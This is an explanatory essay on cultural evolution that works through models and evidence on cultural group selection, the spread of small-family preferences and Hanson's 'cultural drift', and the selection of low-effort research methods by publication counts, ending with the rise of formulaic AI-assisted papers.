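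Fₛₜ × b > c

Here 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, which exceeds 0.1. This comparison has the same form as Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping spreads if the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of helper and helped, exceeds the cost. Smith (2020) explains in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* that in simple cases the two approaches describe the same change from different perspectives.

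But if the two villages continue in the same way, the overall share of givers peaks at about 59 per cent after eight rounds and then falls, because free riders keep becoming more common in Hill village. For the norm to survive, something has to stop that decline and keep the villages different.

### What keeps groups different

Migration tends to make groups alike. If 2 per cent of each village's people swap places with people from the other village in each round, migration alone halves the gap of 60 percentage points between Hill and River in 17 rounds. If newcomers and natives are also moderately conformist, with the strength D = 0.3 used earlier, the gap instead widens until about 92 per cent give in one village and 8 per cent in the other. Conformity makes most migrants adopt the local custom faster than migration can dilute it.

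Punishment can also make giving the better choice for each person, if villagers fine those who don't give and the fine loses them more than 0.1 learners. But punishment stabilises bad norms as easily as good ones, provided that it harms the punished a lot and the punishers only a little. Groups can therefore end up enforcing quite different rules through accidents of history, and competition between groups then selects among those rules.

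The need for coordination also keeps groups different, because some practices benefit people only if their neighbours follow them too. Two groups in identical surroundings may settle on different systems of marriage or inheritance, and a person who switches alone does worse.

Smith doubts that conformity does much to sustain cooperation. In economic games people tend to copy high earners, who are often the most selfish players, and the evidence that people learn to cooperate by conforming is weak. If that is right, punishment must account for most of the cooperation. The theory would then mainly explain cooperation that involves no sacrifice, because people who give to avoid a fine are acting in their own interest.

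### Measuring the differences

Researchers can calculate Fₛₜ for survey answers as geneticists do for genes. Richerson and colleagues report that for neighbouring countries the cultural figure is about ten times the genetic one. For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 herders in northern Kenya whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave. The average Fₛₜ between pairs of the four peoples they studied ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. For comparison, they cite a genetic study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the highest value was 0.002.

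By the rule above, the benefit of a costly norm would have to be 500 times its cost at an Fₛₜ of 0.002. At the Kenyan values, it would have to be between 5 and 12 times, which is demanding but possible. The difference arises because migrants carry their genes with them but can change their customs.

These figures measure what people say is right. Smith notes that people's behaviour sometimes differs from the norms they state, and only behaviour can help a group win.

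### New Guinea clans

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast a norm could spread through the survival of some groups over others. A clan typically disappeared when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to join relatives in other clans. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented cases, the figure was 18 per cent. In *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, Zhang and Mace (2021) give a lower figure of 10 per cent for the same study.

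According to Richerson and colleagues, the study concluded that a norm that helps groups could spread to most of them in 500 to 1,000 years. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that only clans without the norm disappear, and that the surviving clans split to fill the gaps. If a fraction e of the clans without the norm disappears each generation, the ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. The table shows how long the norm would take to spread from a tenth of clans to nine-tenths.

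| Clans without the norm lost per generation | Generations needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 272 | 6,800 |
| 10% (Zhang and Mace) | 42 | 1,040 |
| 16.7% (median) | 24 | 600 |
| 31.3% (highest) | 12 | 290 |

These times are close to the fastest possible, because they assume that the norm alone decides which clans survive. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich concede that the New Guinea records contain little information about which cultural variants the fighting might have favoured. The study measured how quickly clans vanish, and nobody has shown that a particular norm spread this way in New Guinea.

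Turchin, who thinks that war drove the growth of large states, has a more damaging objection. Clans that fight each other mostly belong to the same people and share a culture, so replacing one with another changes the culture little. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely wipe each other out there. He attributes this to the mountains and forests, which keep wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples repeatedly spread their languages over thousands of kilometres.

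The Kenyan data support Turchin's point. Handley and Mathew found Fₛₜ values of only 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people, or between territorial sections of the Turkana. If clans in New Guinea differ as little, a norm's benefits would have to outweigh its disadvantages by at least 17 to 1 before the loss of clans could spread it.

### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan, had different customs of bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich summarise the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's account of how this difference affected competition between them. The Nuer customs led them to maintain larger tribes, so they could field more men in disputes. During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. Many Dinka lineages survived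 and became Nuer.

This explanation does not require the Nuer to have arranged their marriages with war in mind. Such a conquest changes culture more than genes, because the defeated stay in the population but take up the victors' customs. Kelly's argument that marriage payments led to larger tribes, and larger tribes to victory, is plausible, but it rests on a single expansion by a people that differed from its neighbour in more than one way.

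### Whom Kenyan herders think they should help

Handley and Mathew tried to test the theory with a prediction about living people. If competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to help those who share their culture than those who don't. The four peoples they studied (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana) compete for pasture and water and raid one another's herds.

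The researchers read participants 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. They varied whether the stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another people, then asked whether the main character had done the right thing. When the Fₛₜ between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant endorsed cooperation nearly halved. Distance between the groups had no significant effect. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which fits the idea that much of the selection happened through war.

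This support is weaker than it sounds. Cultural difference and distance were strongly correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate, although the correlation was lower for raiding norms (0.63). Nearly everyone asked about a stranger from another people was also assigned the same Fₛₜ value, an average over all six pairs. The main result therefore shows little more than that herders favour helping their own people over outsiders. Cultural group selection predicts that, but so does any theory in which people are loyal to their ethnic group.

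The Rendille are an exception. They endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, though the other clan is culturally closer to them. They are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm by deliberation, in which case people chose it for its expected benefits.

### Three objections

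Turkana raiding parties are hard to explain by kin selection (helping relatives) and reciprocity (helping those who are likely to help back) alone, though many biologists think these are enough to explain human cooperation. The average party has 315 men, according to Richerson and colleagues, and most are not close kin. The men come from several territories, so they cannot rely only on knowing each other's reputations. Their peers at home punish cowardice with beatings and fines.

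This reply leaves open whether punishment can sustain cooperation without group selection. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) points out that in an early model by Boyd and Richerson, punishing free riders was enough to sustain substantial cooperation. It was only when they assumed that punishers also punish people who fail to punish that any norm could be stable, so that something had to select the good ones. The paper questions that assumption. Smith adds that people evaluate and redesign their institutions, and that someone whose fortunes depend on the group has selfish reasons to want good ones.

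Handley and Mathew respond by pointing to the raids. In one Turkana area, raiding accounts for half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know how deadly raiding is, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding them against nearly a million fellow Turkana. If people simply shaped norms to suit themselves, they would presumably have extended the ban to raids on other peoples. This is a fair point against the view that people get the norms they want, but it is weaker evidence for group selection, because raiding would also continue if neither side trusted the other to keep a truce.

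A second objection holds that culture is only a proximate cause, part of how evolved minds respond to their surroundings, and that genes are the ultimate explanation. The biologist Richard Alexander wrote that cultural novelties spread only through the behaviour of "vehicles of gene replication". If so, people in the same surroundings should behave much alike. Richerson and colleagues describe a Tanzanian village where two peoples live side by side. When researchers had villagers divide money with a partner who could reject the offer, the Sukuma made some of the most generous offers on record, while the Pimbwe made quite low ones. The Sukuma also have an elaborate institution of village government that the Pimbwe lack. A study of 277 African societies likewise found that family and kinship customs are more closely associated with shared ancestry, as measured by language, than with local vegetation.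 Genes may explain why people can learn norms, but these differences have their own cultural history.

The remaining objection is that selection among groups is too slow. Richerson and colleagues reply that a timescale of 500 to 1,000 years fits the gradual growth of societies over the past ten millennia, and that imitation and migration can happen without a group collapsing first. This reply is adequate for the rise of states, but it gives little reason to expect the survival of groups to correct a norm that spreads within a century.

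### How far competition limits harmful norms

The New Guinea figures can be used to estimate how strong this check is. In the earlier example, a norm that people find slightly attractive, with a content bias of 0.01 a year, rose from 50 to 73 per cent in a century. A norm with the same bias might be so disastrous for groups that clans where everyone holds it disappear at the median rate of 16.7 per cent a generation, or about 0.67 per cent a year, while clans where nobody holds it never do. Selection between clans would then reduce the norm in proportion to 0.0067 × Fₛₜ, while copying within them would increase it in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − Fₛₜ), so the norm would decline only if Fₛₜ were above 0.6. Richerson and colleagues found a few traits that vary this much between groups, but the highest average Fₛₜ between two Kenyan peoples was about a third of that threshold.

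On these numbers, the survival of groups was a weak check on norms that people like, even before modern times. Some writers argue that modern societies have lost this kind of selection, or that AI will remove it. Imitation and migration can act faster than group survival, but only if a norm's harm becomes visible while some nearby group still lacks the norm. Once every group has adopted it, the groups no longer differ (Fₛₜ is zero), so competition between them cannot select against it.

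Competition also removes only the practices that make a group lose to its rivals, not all those that harm its members. All four Kenyan peoples have norms that favour raiding outsiders. A people that gave up raiding and the readiness to fight that goes with it would risk losing its herds and pastures to neighbours who had not. Competition can therefore help preserve a norm that kills many of the men who follow it.

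## Falling birth rates and the claim of cultural drift

Raiding kills many Kenyan herders but may help their people keep their pastures. A preference for small families is harder to explain, because it directly reduces how many descendants people leave. Yet over the past two centuries, people with very different religions, languages and economies have increasingly limited themselves to about two children or fewer, as *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes.

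Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman used Italy as their example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average number of children per Italian woman fell from about five to about two in the nineteenth century. Parents sometimes have more grandchildren by raising a few strong children instead of many weak ones, but Italian women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Mothers of five had more daughters to whom they could pass on a preference for large families, so the preference for small families could spread only because women also learned from their friends and from other women of their mothers' generation.

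Even then, a preference for small families will not spread if women adopt whatever family size is most common around them. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed that women must be inclined to adopt the preference while only a few people near them hold it.

### Parents and teachers

Boyd and Richerson use prestige to explain why people are disposed to have few children. In passages from *Not By Genes Alone* that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they argue that people who delay marriage and children to invest in education have an advantage in competing for professional jobs. Those jobs bring high status, which leads others to copy the people who hold them. A teacher with one child, for example, may influence hundreds of other people's children.

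The condition for such a variant to spread is easy to derive. Suppose each child learns a preferred family size from their parents with probability a and from a teacher with probability 1 − a. Let p be the share of adults who prefer small families. Compared with other adults, each of them raises r times as many children and teaches t times as many pupils. If couples agree with each other, then

p′ = a × rp/(rp + 1 − p) + (1 − a) × tp/(tp + 1 − p)

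The first fraction is the share of children whose parents prefer small families, and the second is the share of pupils whose teacher does. While the preference is rare, both denominators are close to 1, so p′ is roughly p[ar + (1 − a)t]. A rare variant therefore spreads if

ar + (1 − a)t > 1

Suppose parents have a weight of 0.6 and teachers 0.4, and people who prefer small families have 0.7 times as many children as others but 1.6 times as many pupils. The sum is 0.42 + 0.64 = 1.06, so the preference grows by 6 per cent a generation even though the people who hold it have 30 per cent fewer children. If they were no more likely than others to teach (t = 1), the sum would be only 0.82 and the preference would die out. A book or a machine, which has no children, could also fill the teachers' role.

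Spreading while rare does not guarantee taking over. The full equation gives the following results for the same two ratios:

| Weight of parents | Weight of teachers | Growth per generation while rare | Share where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | × 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | × 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | × 1.06 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1.15 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | × 1.24 | 100% |

At a weight of 0.6, the preference stops spreading at a third of the population, because its advantage among teachers shrinks as people who hold it fill more of the teaching posts. A modest shift of influence from parents to teachers would then spread it to everyone. Mass schooling could have caused such a shift without anyone intending to change family size.

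However, the model predicts change too slow to fit Italy. A rare preference that grows by 6 per cent a generation takes about 300 years to double. Learning from friends is much faster because it can happen every year, while the disadvantage of having fewer children takes effect only once a generation. With one round of copying a year, the content bias of 0.1 used earlier would spread a variant from 1 per cent of people to half in about fifty years.

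### Education in 22 Polish communities

If other people's example affects how many children a woman has, her family size should depend on her neighbours' education as well as her own. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town in rural southern Poland. The communities lie close together, are almost entirely Catholic and have similar economies. Women past childbearing age had 3.8 children on average, but community averages ranged from 3.0 to 4.75.

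A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had 13 per cent fewer children. Women had 18 per cent fewer children where the community's average education was one standard deviation higher, whatever their own education. The researchers controlled for wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market. They predicted 3.25 children for women in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated. Women without a university education had fewer children and better-educated friends where more of their neighbours had a university education.

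Colleran and colleagues emphasise that the community effect was larger than the individual one, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily (10 to 26 per cent and 8 to 19 per cent). More importantly, a single survey cannot show whether the small families or the educated villages came first. Parents with few children can afford to educate each of them for longer, so small families might have produced the educated villages. The data also do not show whether women were copying prestigious neighbours, following the majority or copying at random.

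*Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use* (Colleran and Mace, 2015) compared the same women's contraceptive use with that of their relatives and friends. The odds that a woman had used contraception were 88 per cent higher if her sister had, and 48 per cent higher if another female relative had. Her friends' use also mattered, but her mother's did not. Growing up in the same home could explain part of the resemblance between sisters, but not why friends resemble each other or why daughters do not resemble their mothers. Women had achieved smaller families mainly with the calendar method and other natural methods, which the Church accepts and discusses in compulsory courses before marriage, so new technology was not responsible for the change.

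### Costs and relatives

Economists explain small families by what children cost. The National Academies' *Offspring* (2003) identifies two main components of their models. The first is the time children take, which is worth more to parents who could earn high wages. The second is that parents care about how well each child does as well as how many they have, so the more schooling they want for each child, the more an extra child costs. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) suggest that an evolved psychology that once matched parents' investment to the skills their children needed now leads parents to invest in ever more education.

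On this account, couples get what they intend, and culture only passes on information about costs. The Polish researchers argued that if so, family sizes should vary less where education varies less, and neighbours' education should matter most to highly educated women, who have the most to gain from investing in their children. They found neither pattern, though 22 communities give little statistical power to detect the second. Colleran concedes that the two explanations are hard to separate. A couple may copy a successful family because they have correctly seen that its small size helped. Cultural models also usually assume that high-status people have fewer children, which is what economists try to explain. One reasonable way to combine the explanations is that costs explain why the first couples had fewer children, and copying explains why others with less income and education followed.

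The economic account does not imply that small families are biologically adaptive. They would be adaptive only if families with few, well-educated children eventually left more descendants than large families do, and Colleran reports that nobody has found evidence of this.

Lesley Newson and colleagues offer a different cultural explanation, in which relatives encourage one another to have children slightly more than friends do. In their model, even a weak tendency to do this can keep birth rates high while most of the people someone talks to are relatives. When people move to cities, schools and offices, they hear less of this encouragement, and the norm gradually weakens. The Polish evidence gives this idea little support. Women in better-educated communities had fewer children, but relatives made up the same share of their social networks as in less-educated communities, and sisters and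 other relatives seem to have spread contraception. However, the survey covered communities in one small area at one time, so it cannot rule out that losing touch with relatives contributed to falling birth rates as people moved from villages to cities.

### Would genes have prevented it?

Many biologists expect evolved creatures to behave in ways that increase their number of descendants. According to what Boyd and Richerson call the argument from natural origins, if learning from others tended to reduce people's fitness (their success in leaving descendants), natural selection would have altered or removed the ability to learn that way, so culture should tend to increase fitness. Falling fertility appears to conflict with this expectation, and *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography* (Colleran, 2024) quotes a description of it as the "central theoretical problem of human sociobiology".

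Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, disproved this as a general principle with an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each of which rewards a different behaviour. Some of them find out the current state for themselves, at a cost. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. With b for the benefit of behaving correctly, c for the fraction of it that learning uses up and w for baseline fitness, an individual learner's fitness is always w + b(1 − c). Let q be the share who copy and u the chance that the environment is reset in any generation, after which either state is equally likely. If copying is free, a copier's fitness is

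w + b(1 − q)(1 − u)/(1 − q(1 − u))

When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who has recently checked, so they do better than individual learners. As copying becomes common, more of them copy other copiers and their information gets older. Natural selection therefore increases copying only until the two strategies do equally well.

With w = b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, an individual learner's fitness is 1.5 and the first copier's is 1.9. Selection raises the share of copiers until, at 89 per cent, their fitness has also fallen to 1.5. Average fitness is then the same as if nobody copied, and a quarter of the copiers behave in ways that are wrong for their surroundings. Natural selection produced this culture and does not remove it, because no individual would do better by switching strategy.

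Rogers also rejects the opposite extreme, that genes place no important limits on culture. When learning for oneself takes little effort, few of the snerdwumps in his model copy, and behaviour follows the environment closely. He thinks a more realistic model would probably show selection shaping learning most strongly for behaviours with large effects on fitness. This makes the spread of small families harder to explain, since few behaviours affect fitness more than how many children to have. But selection acts on a way of learning as a whole. Someone who learned only from their parents would avoid the small-family norm but would also miss almost everything useful that other people know. Two centuries, or about eight generations, is also a short time for genes to respond.

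Cultural inheritance from parents might respond sooner. Colleran describes a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which large families always return if children copy their parents' preferences faithfully. In the model, small families last only if new ways of life keep appearing and drawing children away from those preferences.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Richerson and Boyd explain how small families spread, and Hanson asks why nothing has corrected this trend. He thinks falling birth rates are one symptom of a wider failure. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car that leaves the road if it goes too fast for the driver to steer. He thinks cultures stay adaptive only if they are varied enough, and selection among them is strong enough, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in the cultures themselves.

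Hanson argues that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that resisted change. Their surroundings changed slowly, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed a culture that adopted a harmful norm. Since then, he says, governments have merged villages into nations, and national elites have converged on a single set of norms. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, people admire activists who change the culture, and cultures rarely die. He exempts technology and business practices, which individuals can still vary. He is concerned about norms that a whole society enforces, such as those about marriage. These norms can improve only if societies differ and some of them fail.

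Hanson calls the result "cultural drift", which covers much more than random cultural drift. Part of it is a random walk, and part is a predictable return to the habits of our foraging ancestors, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, religion and fertility. The return to foraging habits has a direction, so it is closer to slow value drift. Even the random walk seldom comes from chance in who copies whom, which has almost no effect in a population of millions. Hanson mostly means that activists choose their causes for reasons unrelated to whether the culture will survive. But chance in copying does matter if everyone copies a small elite. When a thousand people set the norms, chance moves an evenly split norm by about 1.6 percentage points per round of copying, however many millions follow them.

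The argument is weakest in its account of the past. Hanson gives no measurement of how strongly selection acted on peasant cultures, and neighbouring Kenyan clans differ so little that selection between them could have removed only very harmful norms. If village cultures were as alike, modern societies have lost less than he supposes. Schooling and contact with people outside the family would then explain the fall in birth rates without any breakdown in selection between cultures. His argument is stronger when applied to a future in which every society shares the same norms.

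Robin Hanson expects the world's population to peak and shrink, and innovation to slow to a halt. He expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, to then replace the present culture. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, he said that the 400,000 Amish double in number every twenty years and would dominate within another couple of centuries. At that rate, they would number about 410 million after 200 years and would take nearly 290 years to reach eight billion. If enough of their children left to lengthen the doubling time to forty years, they would number about 13 million after 200 years.

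The interviewer's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that innovation will stop. The economist whose model Hanson relies on described its results as a possibility rather than a forecast. Boyd thinks scientific institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people, a view Hanson attributes to unfamiliarity with the economics. Hanson agrees that sufficiently cheap human-level AI would keep innovation going.

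But Hanson doubts that AI would end the drift. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* considers AI systems and brain emulations that take their norms from a culture, as people do. Selection among them would probably be much stronger than among people. If owners could copy them faster than the economy grew, and regulators allowed it, the minds' wages would fall to subsistence and those with costly habits would not last. Hanson is unsure whether their cultures would vary more than ours, and sees no reason to expect them to change their norms less readily than we do. He adds that strict human control might stop them from forming separate cultures, and counts this as a neglected drawback of AI safety efforts. It is a drawback only if the surviving cultures would be worth having, and subsistence wages would select for minds that do paid work cheaply, which is only a small part of what makes a culture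 worthwhile.

### Adaptive and good

*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson fears, such as free inquiry and liberal norms, matter only to people who already value them. Hanson replied in the comments that this is the idea, and that he describes the process from outside so that people can see the threat to what they value. He also argued that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive, and so bad by almost anyone's standards.

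A trait is "adaptive" if it tends to persist or multiply in given surroundings, so the term is only clear when we specify what is persisting or multiplying. The preference for small families has spread very successfully, even though people who hold it tend to pass on fewer of their genes. Whether the preference is good for people is a separate question, and a woman who had two children and a career may reasonably think it is. Hanson's own list of possibly maladaptive changes includes more democracy and less war.

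Hanson's best answer is that survival is a condition for achieving anything else, because "maladaptive lineages go away." That is true of lineages, but a maladaptive cultural variant can persist. In the worked example, the preference for small families lasts indefinitely in a third of the population, because children of people who prefer large ones keep adopting it. It dies out only where parents have more than two-thirds of the influence over their children. Richerson and Boyd think Amish customs protect large families in much this way, by blocking the outside influences that changed everyone else. Hanson's forecast therefore depends less on Amish birth rates than on whether the Amish can still limit whom their children learn from once they number in the hundreds of millions.

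## Research methods selected by publication counts

A preference for small families can spread because the people who hold it teach more pupils, even though they have fewer children. Research methods spread similarly. Students learn them from their supervisors and take them to their own laboratories, and supervisors who publish a lot tend to have more students. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that methods which produce many papers will therefore become common, even if the results are unreliable and every scientist is honest.

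### Fifty years of weak studies

Smaldino and McElreath's evidence concerns statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. More participants give a study more power, but they take time and money. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had far too little power, and others have repeated the warning ever since. Smaldino and McElreath combined 44 reviews of social and behavioural science studies published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no upward trend over the period (R² = 0.00097).

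Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their test wrongly supports 5 per cent of the 900 false ones, giving 45 false positives. With a power of 0.8 they also get 80 true positives, so 36 per cent of their positive results are wrong. With a power of 0.24 they get only 24 true positives, so 65 per cent of their positive results are wrong.

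Journals prefer positive results, so a researcher can do well by running many small, cheap studies and publishing the ones that find something. However, the flat trend in statistical power is only modest evidence for selection, because a process that rewards poor methods should make them worse, and power stayed low instead of falling. Perhaps it had already fallen as far as reviewers would tolerate by 1960, or perhaps most researchers ignored the warnings. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the data don't settle this, and they built a model to check that their explanation could work.

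### How the model works

The model has 100 labs, each with three traits that new labs can inherit. Power, W, is the chance that the lab's whole procedure, not just its statistical test, supports a true hypothesis. Effort, e, is the care the lab takes to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. The replication rate is the share of the lab's studies that repeat published work.

A lab could achieve perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then support all the false ones too. Effort reduces this problem. The false positive rate is

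α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Effort also takes time. In each time step, a lab starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result from a new study and no negative ones, and each such paper earns the lab one point. For labs with a power of 0.8 that do only new studies, these rules imply the following:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
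|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% |

At the end of each step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most points founds a new lab that inherits its traits. In most runs, each trait that can evolve has a 1 per cent chance of changing slightly as the new lab inherits it, and these changes are as likely to raise effort as to lower it.

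### What happened in the simulations

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of their model 50 times for a million steps, starting with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8. When only power could change, it rose until labs supported every hypothesis they tested, true or false. They concede that no real lab could get away with this.

They then fixed power at 0.8, as if institutions enforced it, and let effort change. Effort collapsed, which moved the labs from the top row of the table towards the bottom row.

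"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" also tested whether replication could stop the decline in effort, under conditions very favourable to replication. Journals published every replication, whatever it found, and the lab that did it gained half a point. A lab gained a tenth of a point when another lab confirmed its result and lost 100 points when a replication failed. Labs began by devoting 1 per cent of their studies to replication, and this rate could evolve. The paper reported that the rate rose to about 8 per cent, but effort still collapsed.

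That result came from a coding error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found that labs in the original program had always replicated at the starting rate, whatever rate they inherited. In the corrected version, replication climbs to nearly 100 per cent after about 730,000 steps and then declines. Effort still collapses, the false positive rate still reaches 67 per cent, and the other main results hold.

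The payoffs explain this path. At an effort of 75, a new study has a 12.5 per cent chance of a positive result, so it earns an eighth of a point on average, while a replication earns half a point for certain. Labs therefore take up replication, and because journals accept replications whatever the outcome, the labs that do them quickly and carelessly earn the most. If we ignore the penalties, new studies earn more on average again once effort falls below about 4, because more than half of them then give positive results.

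When Smaldino and McElreath also fixed the replication rate at 25 and 50 per cent, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. To see why, they compared careful labs, with an effort of 75, to careless labs, with an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful labs scored higher on average, but a few careless labs avoided a failed replication by luck and had the highest scores. The highest-scoring of ten labs founds each new one, so the luckiest labs' scores matter more than the average score.

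This conclusion may depend on such harsh competition. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, got similar results in a later model when labs founded new labs in proportion to the number of papers they published. But that model has no replication studies, so it cannot show whether penalties would work under gentler selection.

### Why nobody has to chase the metric

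No lab in the model tries to publish more. Labs keep the methods they start with, and changes between generations are random, so the model includes cultural selection but no guided variation. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked animals left more offspring, not because any of them stretched.

People who deliberately game a metric know what it rewards and act accordingly. Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more people rely on a measure for decisions, the more they corrupt it. One group of researchers showed how easy this is by inventing an author, writing six fake papers that cited the group's own work, and posting them on a university server. The researchers' scores on the h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has, rose sharply. In the model, by contrast, the head of a lab may sincerely believe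 that small studies are good enough, and the belief spreads because labs that hold it do well.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Smaldino contrasts this explanation with incompetence and fraud. According to Smaldino and McElreath, the common misunderstandings of statistics all seem to make positive results more likely. If scientists were merely incompetent, their mistakes should hurt their careers about as often as they help. The one-sided pattern is decent evidence for selection, though people may also be slow to notice an error that benefits them.

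Deliberate gaming and selection among honest researchers probably both occur in science, and they can be hard to tell apart. Between 1974 and 2014, the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as frequent in the abstracts of biomedical papers. Researchers may have chosen these words to impress editors, or students may have picked them up from successful papers. In either case, the habits that last are those that help researchers publish, just as engagement can select habits in social media posts and profit can select them in firms. Catching cheats would stop some of the gaming, but it would not stop selection among honest researchers.

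### Longer publication lists, but not more output

The model implies that researchers will publish more and more, which seems to fit the record of evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre. Those hired in 2005 had 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had 22. But Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, points out that these counts can rise without anyone doing more work. Ten researchers who each write one paper can list ten papers each, instead of one, if they put all their names on every paper.

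Leibel examined more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five science, engineering and health fields. Recent cohorts appear on more papers than earlier ones, but after dividing the credit among co-authors, Leibel found that output was flat or falling in every field. This counts against the idea that researchers in these fields are producing papers ever faster. Publication counts may still have selected for large teams. Smaldino and McElreath had noted that contributing a little to many projects produces a longer publication list than contributing a lot to a few. Leibel's sample also excludes psychology and the social sciences, which supplied much of the evidence on statistical power.

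### When careful work pays

Labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model draw their hypotheses blindly, and effort does nothing to improve the draw. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this assumption. In their model, effort also goes into theory and reading, which help a lab to choose hypotheses that are likely to be true. The chance that a hypothesis is true is

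P(T) = [b₀ + b₁(e − 1)] / e

which rises from b₀ at the lowest effort towards b₁. If b₀ is 1 per cent and b₁ is 25 per cent, a lab with an effort of 2 picks a true hypothesis 13 per cent of the time, and a lab with an effort of 10 does so about 23 per cent of the time.

In one simulation, 100 labs competed to publish, with no replication. Their effort collapsed when the share of true hypotheses was fixed, whether at 1 per cent or 25 per cent, since less careful labs did not end up testing more false ones. But when labs had to work to find the better hypotheses, effort rose and false positives fell almost to 4 per cent, the lowest rate the available methods allowed. A lab that became slightly less careful then tested more false hypotheses and still rejected most of them, so it published less.

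Methods have to be accurate even when theory is good. With these figures, high effort is stable only if the best methods can keep false positives to about 8 per cent or less. A little replication relaxes that requirement, but replication without theory also failed to keep effort high in this model.

Stewart and Plotkin stress that the low-effort outcome always remains possible. Under their formulas, with the figures above, a careful lab can publish at most 28 per cent of its studies, while a lab at minimum effort finds support for every hypothesis and publishes everything. High effort survives only because labs change in small steps, and a slightly careless lab does worse than its rivals. A lab that went straight to minimum effort would publish more than any of them. The two models therefore disagree less than their titles suggest: theory protects a field against gradual decline, but not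 against the sudden arrival of an easy way to mass-produce papers.

### Papers made with AI

AI may have made formulaic papers easier to produce. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data that anyone can download straight into analysis software. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

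A recent round of the survey covers more than 700 variables, which can form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no pair were related, a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag about 12,000 of them. Suchak and colleagues looked at 28 papers that each reported a link with depression. After they corrected for the number of links tested, only 13 of the 28 links were still statistically significant. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data.

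The problem extends well beyond one survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, identified nine health datasets with a suspicious surge in papers. Researchers published 23,005 papers using them in 2025, about three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using one database of American health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

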